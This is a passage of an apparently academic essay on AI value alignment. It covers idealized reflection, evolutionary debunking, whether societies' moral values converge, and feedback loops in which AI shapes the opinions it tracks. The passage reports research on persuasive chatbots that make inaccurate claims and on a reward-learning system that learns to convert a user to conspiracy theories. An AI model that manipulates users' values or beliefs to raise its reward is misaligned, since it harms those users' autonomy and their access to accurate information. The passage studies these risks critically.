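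David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks the more basic question of why we should prefer the moral judgements of people who are calm and well informed. We trust an accurate clock because there is a fact about what time it is and the clock helps us get it right. A moral realist can similarly say that good conditions for judgement help people get moral facts right. But some philosophers hold that a change is good *because* an ideal judge would approve of it. On their view, there is no goodness independent of the judge's approval for the judge to detect, so they need some other reason to prefer this judge to a tired and angry one.

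Despite his earlier objections, Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information matters because it makes our attitudes fit the things they are about. Fred wants a diamond, and he wants box A because he is mistaken about the box. This is a good reason to correct factual errors, including the rumour in country B, but a less obvious reason to remove someone's hatred, which may persist when the person knows all the facts.

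Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may call it brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. The designer has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the book, and cannot leave that decision to the ideal judge without first choosing who that judge is.

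Yudkowsky saw this circularity and replied that the AI should begin with people's present idea of wisdom, ask how they would revise it if they knew more and thought faster, and then repeat the question with the revised idea. This makes the procedure well defined, but different starting points may lead to different results. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have only as much authority over us as we choose to give them. He still finds it useful to ask what he would think if he understood a situation better. A designer can likewise use reflection as a source of advice, while taking responsibility for choosing which hypothetical selves to consult.

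### The order of the arguments

Even a single person with fixed information may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments. One of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, believes three things that cannot all be true. He thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

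Suppose Giovanni first reads a vivid account of a distant child's death. He decides that buying the suit is wrong, and when he later hears an argument that we have special duties to people in front of us, he dismisses it as an excuse. If he had heard that argument first, he might have accepted it and found the account sad but irrelevant. Both versions of Giovanni have heard the same things, hold consistent views, and endorse those views on reflection. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so no real person could try every order.

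Yudkowsky would have the AI predict many possible outcomes and act only where they largely agree, leaving other decisions open. If the first attempt found no agreement, he would allow a second order of evaluation, but not trying every order until one gave a pleasing answer. Programmers who disliked the outcome of the whole procedure could try at most three versions, which he calculates as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He also accepted that several stable outcomes might exist and didn't mind which one people reached as long as it was a good place to live, a condition that is itself an evaluative standard.

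He expected some agreement because the wishes of groups that hate each other conflict and tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone are compatible. He thought that if reflection produced no agreement at all, the AI should conclude that humanity does not want anything in this sense, and stop. Stopping is safe, but it would leave the designer without guidance on the questions where people most need it.

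### Reflection on where morality came from

Some arguments could drastically change people's values whatever order they are presented in. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

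Some of these arguments target a single value, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others target morality as a whole. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", but point out that an unsound argument could still change what an AI system does.

Constructivists might hope to avoid this problem, since they don't claim that our values track independent facts. Dale and Saad reply with the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up the belief after learning how it evolved. If the right values are the ones people would keep after fully informed reflection, the belief is mistaken by the constructivist's own test. The same could happen to values that matter much more to us. For example, an AI system that learned to distrust tribal loyalties might also stop giving special importance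 to friends and family.

A designer could try to keep such arguments away from the system, but Dale and Saad expect a capable AI to find them anyway. It might even infer from the censorship that the arguments would justify changing its values. Dale and Saad recommend systems that err toward revising their values too little and that let human overseers correct them. They argue that a powerful system could do irreparable harm by adopting a bad value, whereas people can usually correct an overcautious system later.

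They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when a large majority or all of its members agreed. In their toy example, the members are three copies of GPT-4: a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. A researcher gives them fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that premature death is bad, then asks whether they would kill a person for a slightly larger budget. The design works in this case if at least one member refuses.

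Dale and Saad acknowledge that the proposal assumes waiting is usually safe, which is false in combat or on a motorway. It is also false where a serious injustice is already under way. If such a parliament in 1800 had included members modelled on a Quaker, a merchant and a planter, the Quaker would have vetoed any expansion of slavery, and the planter would have vetoed abolition.

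## Agreement across societies: the dispute over Huemer's argument

A moral parliament in 1800 might have deadlocked over slavery, but every country has since made it illegal. These countries differ in religion, wealth and political system, so a designer might take their agreement as evidence that they moved in the right direction. A learner could also measure moral convergence, the movement of different societies towards the same values, without judging anyone's reasons. In the mirror example, if forty other countries had moved in the same direction as country A and only two in the same direction as country B, the learner would extend A's trend and treat B's as unreliable.

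### Huemer's argument from convergence

Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) defends a realist version of this idea. By "liberalism" he means the broad view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Nearly every moral philosopher today shares this view. Huemer argues that societies have moved towards liberalism for so long, and in so many places, because it is correct.

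Huemer cites changes in many practices. In the small non-state societies that anthropologists and archaeologists have studied, an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of people were killed by other people. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could sentence people to death for gossiping or stealing cabbages, and investigators tortured suspected witches until they named others. Over the past four centuries, all of Europe and most of the rest of the world have abolished torture. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half are now, and women's suffrage has spread widely since about 1920.

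Huemer doubts that chance could have produced this pattern, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have moved in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes moved the other way. The growth of the Atlantic slave trade and the rise of eugenics are two possible counterexamples, though he could treat both as interruptions of a longer trend.

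Huemer argues that evolution cannot explain the shift toward liberal values. If these values had always helped people have more surviving children, they would have spread long before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution explains only the illiberal values that people have been abandoning. If they began to help recently, the change came much too fast. Legal segregation lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had fewer children. Huemer also considers a gene that makes people liberal once they are rich and secure, but notes that aristocrats were rich and secure and oppressed everybody else.

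Culture can change fast enough to explain these trends, but Huemer thinks that cultural explanations leave too much to coincidence. Lincoln freed most enslaved Americans partly to win a war, which does not explain why slavery also ended everywhere else. Industrial economies may have had less use for slavery, but that would not explain why the same centuries brought votes for women, the end of judicial torture and declining enthusiasm for war.

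His own explanation is that people can discover some moral truths by reflection, as they discover truths of mathematics. Bias and upbringing interfere with this ability, but less in some people than in others. Even the least biased usually see only a little further than their neighbours. John Locke argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, yet he would not tolerate atheists. Reformers like Locke tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so opinion moves a short way towards the truth, and the next reformers start from there. (Eugenicists also included professors and judges, so influential people can spread errors by the same route.)

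If Huemer is right, moral beliefs systematically tend to become more accurate, which an extrapolating learner must assume. Step 3 of the argument against extrapolation would then fail for long, worldwide trends, because moral regress would rarely produce such a trend.

But Huemer relies on more than the direction of history. If societies had converged on conquest and torture instead, he would presumably not conclude that these were right, because he thinks liberalism is plausible before we look at any history, and because a taste for conquest looks like a bias that benefits whoever holds it. He argues that liberal beliefs go against the biases that culture and evolution would lead us to expect, such as the belief that one's own group is superior.

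That belief is easy to discredit, since every group can hold it about itself and they cannot all be right. The view that everyone should put their own people first is harder to discredit, because every group could hold it without contradiction. To call that view a bias, we must already accept the liberal assumption that outsiders matter as much as insiders. A learner that only counted societies would leave out the part of Huemer's argument that rules out a convergence on conquest.

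### Hopster: the changes were not separate

Hopster accepts that there is a trend, though he thinks it partly reflects a Western perspective and a selective choice of examples. He denies that the trend requires a remarkable coincidence, because the changes influenced each other. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposing one meant opposing the other. American campaigners for racial and for sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries also followed examples abroad, as French revolutionaries followed American ones. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations.

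Shared conditions account for more of the pattern. Many societies grew richer, healthier and more industrial over the same period, and similar problems often call for similar norms. For example, traders who regularly deal with other ethnic groups need rules that both sides accept. Europe's experience of Nazi rule also gave many countries the same reason to distrust racism.

Hopster also argues that moral reasoning can change people's views without discovering independent moral facts, because people dislike being inconsistent. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may change her mind when a friend asks what the difference is. Huemer objects that logic alone does not require anyone to widen their concern, because that also takes the premise that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. Hopster agrees that this premise is a moral one, and he grants that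 people can also become consistent by narrowing their concern. A man who gives to the poor of his own country but not to foreigners could stop giving to the poor at home. Hopster thinks events such as wars and campaigns by excluded groups help determine whether people widen or narrow their concern.

His account predicts that values will change when and where trade, industry and contact change, and that isolated societies will not join the trend. Huemer's argument would gain support if societies with little contact reached liberal values separately, or gave up a profitable practice while their circumstances stayed the same.

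The history of abolition offers some evidence for both theories. People had argued against slavery long before the nineteenth century, and Hopster cites work by Nigel Pleasants suggesting that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a practical alternative. This timing is harder to explain if moral insight was the main cause. But many historians now think that the British slave trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it. Huemer could also reply that prosperity and contact with strangers reduce bias, in which case both theories predict much the same dates.

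### Cofnas and Arvan: liberalism and self-interest

On Hopster's account, it is partly an accident that liberal values were the ones that spread. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that it was no accident, because most people in any society dislike being bullied, exploited or attacked, and they demand protection when they gain enough power.

Cofnas begins much earlier than Huemer, who assumes that the earliest societies had badly mistaken values. Our distant ancestors probably lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do. Then hunter-gatherers banded together against would-be bullies. According to the anthropological work that Cofnas cites, no recorded group of nomadic foragers lets one adult man give direct orders to another, and all of them have rules for sharing meat from large animals. Hierarchy returned with farming, which could feed armies. The liberal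 trend is therefore partly a return to an older arrangement, at least among men within a group, though life between groups could be extremely violent.

Even violent people may want peace. A Yanomamö man in the Amazon told an anthropologist, "We are tired of fighting", but added that the others could not be trusted. Each side has a reason to attack first if it expects the other to break a truce. A state that punishes attackers can end this. Signs of violent injury appeared on 2.7 per cent of skeletons from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities, compared with 13.4 per cent of hunter-gatherer skeletons. Buchanan and Powell also explain most of Europe's fall in violence by state punishment. Cofnas notes that the American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, although nobody thinks Americans have become more opposed to murder.

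Self-interest does not obviously explain concern for other people, so Cofnas also appeals to empathy, which grows as life becomes safer, and to the example that one group's success sets for another. In 1780 an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard a reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared everyone born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the men behind the American Revolution had not already applied the truth of human equality to her if they had discovered it.

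On this account, groups should win rights roughly in the order in which they gain power, and people should care less about foreigners. The second prediction fits the evidence fairly well. Cofnas reports that the United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that 57 per cent of likely voters in a 2017 poll thought it spent too much. Concern for those who cannot exert pressure themselves would favour Huemer. The British petitioners against slavery mostly acted for strangers, and concern for animals has grown although animals cannot organise. Cofnas can attribute both to empathy, which he thinks evolved to help relatives and cooperative partners. But a realist may reply that empathy, whatever its origin, is how people notice that others matter.

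Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this history but draws a different conclusion. He agrees that, given this history, convergence does not support Huemer's kind of realism, on which moral facts are independent of what anyone wants. But some philosophers hold that moral facts are facts about what it is rational for people to do, given their own aims. If they are right, a process driven by self-interest could lead people towards the moral truth.

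Theories of this kind give different reasons for treating others fairly. David Gauthier argues that rational people would accept limits on their behaviour as part of a bargain that everyone could accept. Arvan's own theory starts from uncertainty about the future. Breaking norms against theft or murder often ends in disaster for the offender, so a prudent person avoids the risk and looks for terms that are fair to others. Peter Vanderschraaf uses models in which people learn from repeated bargaining and tend to settle near equal shares.

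Arvan thinks observation can test these mechanisms. His view gains support if rulers make concessions when unrest makes oppression harmful to their interests, and if they or their successors are better off afterwards. Cases in which rulers left themselves worse off in the long run by freeing people who posed no threat would fit Huemer's view better. Arvan concedes that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit from oppression all their lives, and that this raises the question whether moral requirements apply to them. Most people would say the requirements do apply, which is a serious difficulty for his theory. A government that could easily prevent revolts would also lose much of its self-interested reason to treat people as equals.

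A designer does not need to settle this dispute to see why it matters. If societies were about as likely to converge on liberal values whether or not they had discovered moral truth, then their convergence should hardly change our confidence that those values are correct. This is not evidence against the values. Cofnas goes further and concludes that if his explanation is the better one, liberal beliefs are unlikely to match objective moral truth, but that follows only if nothing else supports those beliefs.

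### How 94 societies can count as two

Because societies copy, conquer and trade with each other, their moral changes are not independent pieces of evidence. Researchers who compare cultures call this Galton's problem.

To see how much the dependence matters, suppose that the measured change in each society's values is μ + c + e. μ is the change we want to estimate, c is a chance influence on every society at once, such as a world war, and e is a chance influence on one society alone. Let σ² be the combined variance of c and e, and let r be the share of it that comes from c. Then r is also the correlation between the measured changes in any two societies.

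Averaging n societies partly cancels the local influences but not the common one. The variance of the average is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. An average of m independent societies would have variance σ²/m. Setting these variances equal gives the effective sample size, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Strimling and colleagues' study of changing norms covered 94 societies. With a correlation of 0.5, these would count as 94/47.5, or about two.

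| Correlation between societies | Effective size of 20 societies | Effective size of 94 societies | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 94 | None |
| 0.02 | 14.5 | 32.9 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real correlations vary. Australia, for example, has much more in common with New Zealand than with Pakistan. But the table gives a learner a practical reason to look for isolated societies instead of just adding more societies. Ten societies with a correlation of 0.02 would count as 8.5 independent ones, more than four times as many as 94 societies with a correlation of 0.5. Isolated societies are rare now, and those of the past seldom left survey data.

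### Whether values are converging

The most direct evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions included in every round. For each question, they calculated the spread of the countries' averages in each round. The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience, and it grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

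The researchers give examples of countries that have moved apart. Scores for whether something is justifiable run from 0 to 1.

| Question | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce is justifiable | Australia: 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan: 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada: 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Obedience is important in children | Australia: 39% to 18% | Pakistan: 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |

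The two countries moved in opposite directions only on obedience. Both became more accepting of divorce and homosexuality, but one moved faster. The average can therefore rise while the countries move apart, which helps to reconcile the result with *Emancipating Sexuality*, an earlier study that used the same survey and reported a rise in values that favour individual freedom over obedience. Even so, Jackson and Medvedev found that on the seven questions with the greatest divergence, averages in Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable while those in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more liberal.

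Huemer could answer that divergence may be temporary. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped curve, one some decades behind the other. Support for a reform might be 12 per cent in the leading country and 2 per cent in the other, later 73 and 27, and finally 98 and 88. The gap grows from 10 points to 46 and then shrinks back to 10. The survey data fit the first half of this pattern. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but were no further apart in the 2010s. Huemer's trends also run over centuries and include slavery and torture, whereas the survey questions on which countries diverged most concern sex, divorce, suicide and obedience.

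Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, suggests a reason to expect the gaps to last. He compares modernisation to water on a seed, because it gives people resources to use according to the values they already have. On this view, wealth could make a tolerant society more tolerant and help a traditional one strengthen its traditions. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, a short summary of the idea, adds that differences between rice-growing and wheat-growing areas of China widened during forty years of rapid growth. Talhelm acknowledges that the model does not yet explain where the initial values come from or when differences should shrink. If the gaps between regions narrow over the next few decades, the S-shaped curve will look like the better description.

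The survey also supports Hopster only in part. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, as we would expect if countries copy those they deal with most. After allowing for wealth, religion and other differences, the standardised coefficient linking geographical closeness to similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. But contact between distant regions also grew during these decades, and their values moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that globalisation and contact are not enough to produce agreement.

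Education may be a common cause of whatever agreement exists across societies. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that people with more education tend to hold values closer to those of Western societies, wherever they live. Huemer would expect this if education helps people overcome their biases through reasoning. But we would equally expect it if schools and universities around the world teach from Western models. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing graduates of institutions that differ in how much they take from the West. If only Western-style education had the effect, the agreement among graduates in different countries would largely reflect similar teaching.

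### Colonial rule as a test

Huemer counts the end of the British and French empires as evidence of moral progress. The spread of colonial rule is a useful test of his method, because governments once widely agreed on it and have since repudiated it.

In 1884 and 1885, representatives of fourteen governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African ruler took part. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. Meanwhile, the United States took the Philippines, and Japan took Taiwan and Korea. A learner that counted governments in 1910 would have found monarchies and republics on three continents, with different religions, all claiming the right to rule peoples they considered less civilised.

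A local fashion cannot explain agreement on this scale. Nothing peculiar to Belgium could explain why Japan wanted colonies. Similarly, averaging many societies in the model cancels local influences but not common ones. Steamships, quinine and machine guns had made conquest easier for every industrial power, each government feared that its rivals would claim territory first, and many officials believed in racial hierarchy. Governments also copied each other, as they later did with sterilisation laws.

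The Berlin agreement committed its signatories to help suppress slavery and improve the lives of Africans. A liberal cause therefore spread together with a programme of conquest, and governments used the cause to justify the conquest. A learner that followed the agreement would have adopted both.

In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly called for an end to colonial rule by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including those of Britain, France and the United States. Some governments had changed their minds by then, but many of the 89 votes came from former colonies that had no vote at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85.

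Huemer could say that a few decades of agreement among imperial powers are not the kind of convergence he means. But he also says that people admired conquerors throughout most of history, which is why we still call Alexander "the Great". That agreement lasted far longer than the present one against conquest. It included societies that had little contact with each other, but winners everywhere had the same reason to praise winning. Checking for contact between the societies would therefore not have revealed the mistake.

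Counting more governments in 1910 would not have exposed the error either. People under colonial rule were already objecting to it in petitions and revolts, but a learner that counted only governments would have left out their objections.

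## When AI causes the change it is tracking

A learner that counted governments in 1910 would have recorded the spread of colonial rule without adding to it. A present-day AI system can influence the values it tracks, because the people who hold them also talk to it. If it expresses the values it expects them to hold in twenty years, some of them may adopt those values now. If they do, the next survey will record the shift, and the system will project it forward as part of the trend.

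### A forecast that makes itself come true

Suppose support for a policy rises by d points per period for reasons unrelated to AI. An AI system measures r, the current rate of change, and expresses the level of support it expects k periods from now, which is kr points above the present level. In each period people also move a fraction m of the way towards the AI's position, which adds mkr points. Once the rate settles, r = d + mkr, so r = d/(1 − mk).

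With d = 1, m = 0.3 and k = 2, the steady rate is 1/0.4 = 2.5 points per period. Opinion approaches this rate gradually. After a rise of 1 point, the AI takes a position 2 points ahead, and people move 0.6 of a point towards it on top of the 1 point they would have moved anyway. The next survey shows a rise of 1.6 points, so the AI takes a position 3.2 points ahead. The next three rises are about 1.96, 2.18 and 2.31 points.

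At the steady rate, the AI correctly predicts that support will rise by 5 points over two periods, but without the AI it would have risen by only 2. A designer who checked the forecasts against surveys, as Ghenis recommends, would conclude that the system modelled public opinion well, even though the AI caused a share mk of the change, which here is 60 per cent.

The table keeps d at 1 and m at 0.3 and varies how far ahead the AI looks.

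| Position the AI takes | mk | Steady change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods behind | −0.6 | 0.625 points |
| Present opinion | 0 | 1 point |
| 1 period ahead | 0.3 | 1.4 points |
| 2 periods ahead | 0.6 | 2.5 points |
| 3 periods ahead | 0.9 | 10 points |
| 4 periods ahead | 1.2 | No steady rate |

An AI trained on old opinions slows the change, which is one way following opinion can reinforce the status quo. When mk is 1 or more, the rate grows without limit. With k = 4, support rises by 1, 2.2, 3.6 and then 5.4 points, and the rises keep growing until support nears 100 per cent or people stop listening.

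The same calculation applies to a decline. If d is −1, the steady rate is −2.5, so in country B the AI would speed up the loss of the minority's right to hold office. The AI would also amplify drift. Suppose opinion has no trend, but a scandal moves it by 1 point. The AI's response moves it by another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, until it has moved 2.5 points in total. Random movements that used to be independent would then have momentum, which makes chance hard to tell from a trend.

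ProgressGym's coevolve task simulates this kind of loop with language models in place of people. Real people differ in how much they listen, and m need not stay constant, but the formula shows which quantity matters most, and researchers have begun to measure parts of it.

### Lock-in through double counting

Feedback can also stop beliefs from changing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model an AI adviser that only pools what people tell it, without making forecasts. The AI and a group of people estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person takes a new, imprecise measurement and tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

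People treat the AI's announcement as independent evidence, but it already includes the opinions they gave the AI. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the AI counts them again in the next round.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's announcement. A weight of 1 means full trust, and a weight of 0.1 means treating a report as one tenth as precise as stated. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth, but if it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it. The group then becomes certain of a wrong answer, which is called lock-in. With 100 people, this happens when both weights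 are just above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust reports less as the group grows, so a large N does not guarantee lock-in.

The product plays the same role as mk, and both have a critical value of 1. Above 1, the extrapolating AI makes values change ever faster, whereas the pooling AI makes beliefs settle and become harder to change. The Bayesian model also assumes that there is a true answer and that people keep measuring it. This assumption fits a factual belief, such as the rumour in country B, better than values, because philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts to measure.

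Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy acted as an expert authority, but it learned its views from the other 100. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court, they started out balanced and ended at about 0.9. But copies of one model may agree more readily than people do. The researchers also told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that could correct their views.

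For real-world evidence, the researchers used a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. If the loop operates, users' messages should become less varied, and the loss should speed up when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the messages fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version. Among the heaviest users, all six measures showed a loss after new versions arrived, but only two of the losses were statistically significant.

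Qiu and colleagues call this partial support and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that users' values had become more alike, let alone worse.

### How far a conversation can move opinion

Experiments on persuasion give a more direct estimate of AI's influence. In the largest, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

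The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points more than the control condition. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Information about the individual user added less than 1 point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the user's moral values. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

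The models made 466,769 checkable claims, and an automated fact-checker judged 81 per cent of them accurate. But the methods that made AI more persuasive generally made it less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

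Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) obtained a stronger result in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with skilled people who could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

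The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If these results hold for moral questions, m will be about as large for a change that rests on errors as for one that corrects them.

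Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the average participant started at 50 and the AI argued for 100, the lasting effect closed about 4 per cent of the gap. With m = 0.04 and k = 2, the feedback loop would speed up a trend by less than a tenth.

But people talk to chatbots more than once. If each of ten conversations in a period closed 4 per cent of the remaining gap, together they would close about a third of the original gap, which is near the 0.3 in the first example. The experiments do not show whether effects add up this way. They also tested AI that was instructed to persuade, and an assistant that merely answered in line with the values people are expected to hold in the future would probably have less influence.

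### Moral learning and distortion in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Claude models classified the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

The researchers looked for three kinds of harm: users forming false beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acting against their own values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a user asked Claude forty times whether they were a good person, for example, the potential for harm to their value judgements would be severe. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened.

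| What might be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. When users did hand over moral judgements, they had nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they seldom disputed it.

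The finding of no distorted value judgements depends on how the classifier defines them. It could report one only if a user adopted a value from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. Under "genuine moral learning", the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new position represents their own values. Signs of learning include pushing back, feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". If neither description clearly fits, the classifier should answer "unknown".

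Some of these signs are process markers, since they concern how the user came to the new view. But the decisive one, the absence of regret, is a form of backward endorsement. Suppose a chatbot talks a user into despising a minority, and he argues at first but ends up relieved to have a clear view. His conversation fits the description of moral learning. If another user decides after a conversation that she must stop underpaying her cleaner, but later resents the chatbot for talking her into it, her conversation fits the description of distortion.

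The researchers used a different test for beliefs about reality, which counted as distorted only if they were false or unfounded. Most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. If the researchers had required regret for beliefs too, they would have missed most of these cases. They could not apply the test they used for beliefs to values without first deciding which values are mistaken.

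The reliability checks do not resolve this problem. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the checks also cannot measure how often two people would disagree.

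These checks covered the ratings of potential and of risk factors such as dependence on the AI, but not the classifier's distinction between moral learning and distortion. While developing the classifier, the researchers found no clear case of distorted values to test it on.

When a user explicitly states regret, the rater has little to decide, so a "yes" depends mainly on what the user wrote. A "no" depends more on the rater's own judgement, because the rater must decide whether the user has integrated a view thoughtfully or only repeated it. Two careful raters could disagree about this, especially if one disliked the new view. Each rating also covers a single conversation, so the classifier would miss regret that came a year later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may never return to tell the chatbot about it.

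They also found that users gave more positive feedback than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer who trained a model on this feedback might therefore unintentionally increase the model's influence.

### Comparison groups without AI

Unlike regret, a comparison group can show how much change AI caused. In the first example, towns with the AI would move by 2.5 points per period and similar towns without it would move by 1, so the AI's effect would be 1.5 points per period. Researchers would need to choose at random which towns get the AI, because places that take up AI early probably differ in other ways.

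Such groups are hard to keep separate because people without a chatbot still talk to those who have one and read articles that AI helped to write. Part of the AI's effect would then reach the comparison group, so the measured difference would be too small. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. A company could also give some users a version that expresses present opinion and others one that extrapolates two periods ahead. This would measure the effect of extrapolation without requiring anyone to give up AI.

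A designer could use the comparison group to prevent the runaway growth. Suppose the AI ignores its own users' opinions and expresses the values it expects the comparison group to hold two periods from now. Its users move towards that position until they are 2 points ahead of the comparison group, after which both groups move 1 point per period. This works for any m above 0 and up to 1, because the AI no longer learns from people it has influenced.

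The system would then track change that it had not caused, but that change would not necessarily be good. In country B, the comparison group would continue to turn against the minority. If a chatbot gave other voters good evidence that the rumour was false and they changed their minds, the experiment would correctly attribute the difference to AI. Most readers would call that difference an improvement. AI can also influence people for the worse by similar means. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some studies in which chatbots persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and others in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them.

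### What people would have valued without AI

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem mathematically. The usual model of a decision-making machine scores every outcome with one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which changes over time and which the machine's actions can alter. The same person can therefore score the same outcome differently before and after the machine has influenced them.

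In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is zero after the second theory and positive from the third, so the system learns to convert him.

Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should count in this case. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores also fit a case in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob believes the rumour about the minority and hates to hear anyone question it, but once he has heard the evidence, he is glad that someone did. The scores don't distinguish this Bob from the first one, just as the survey figures didn't show whether country A or country B was improving.

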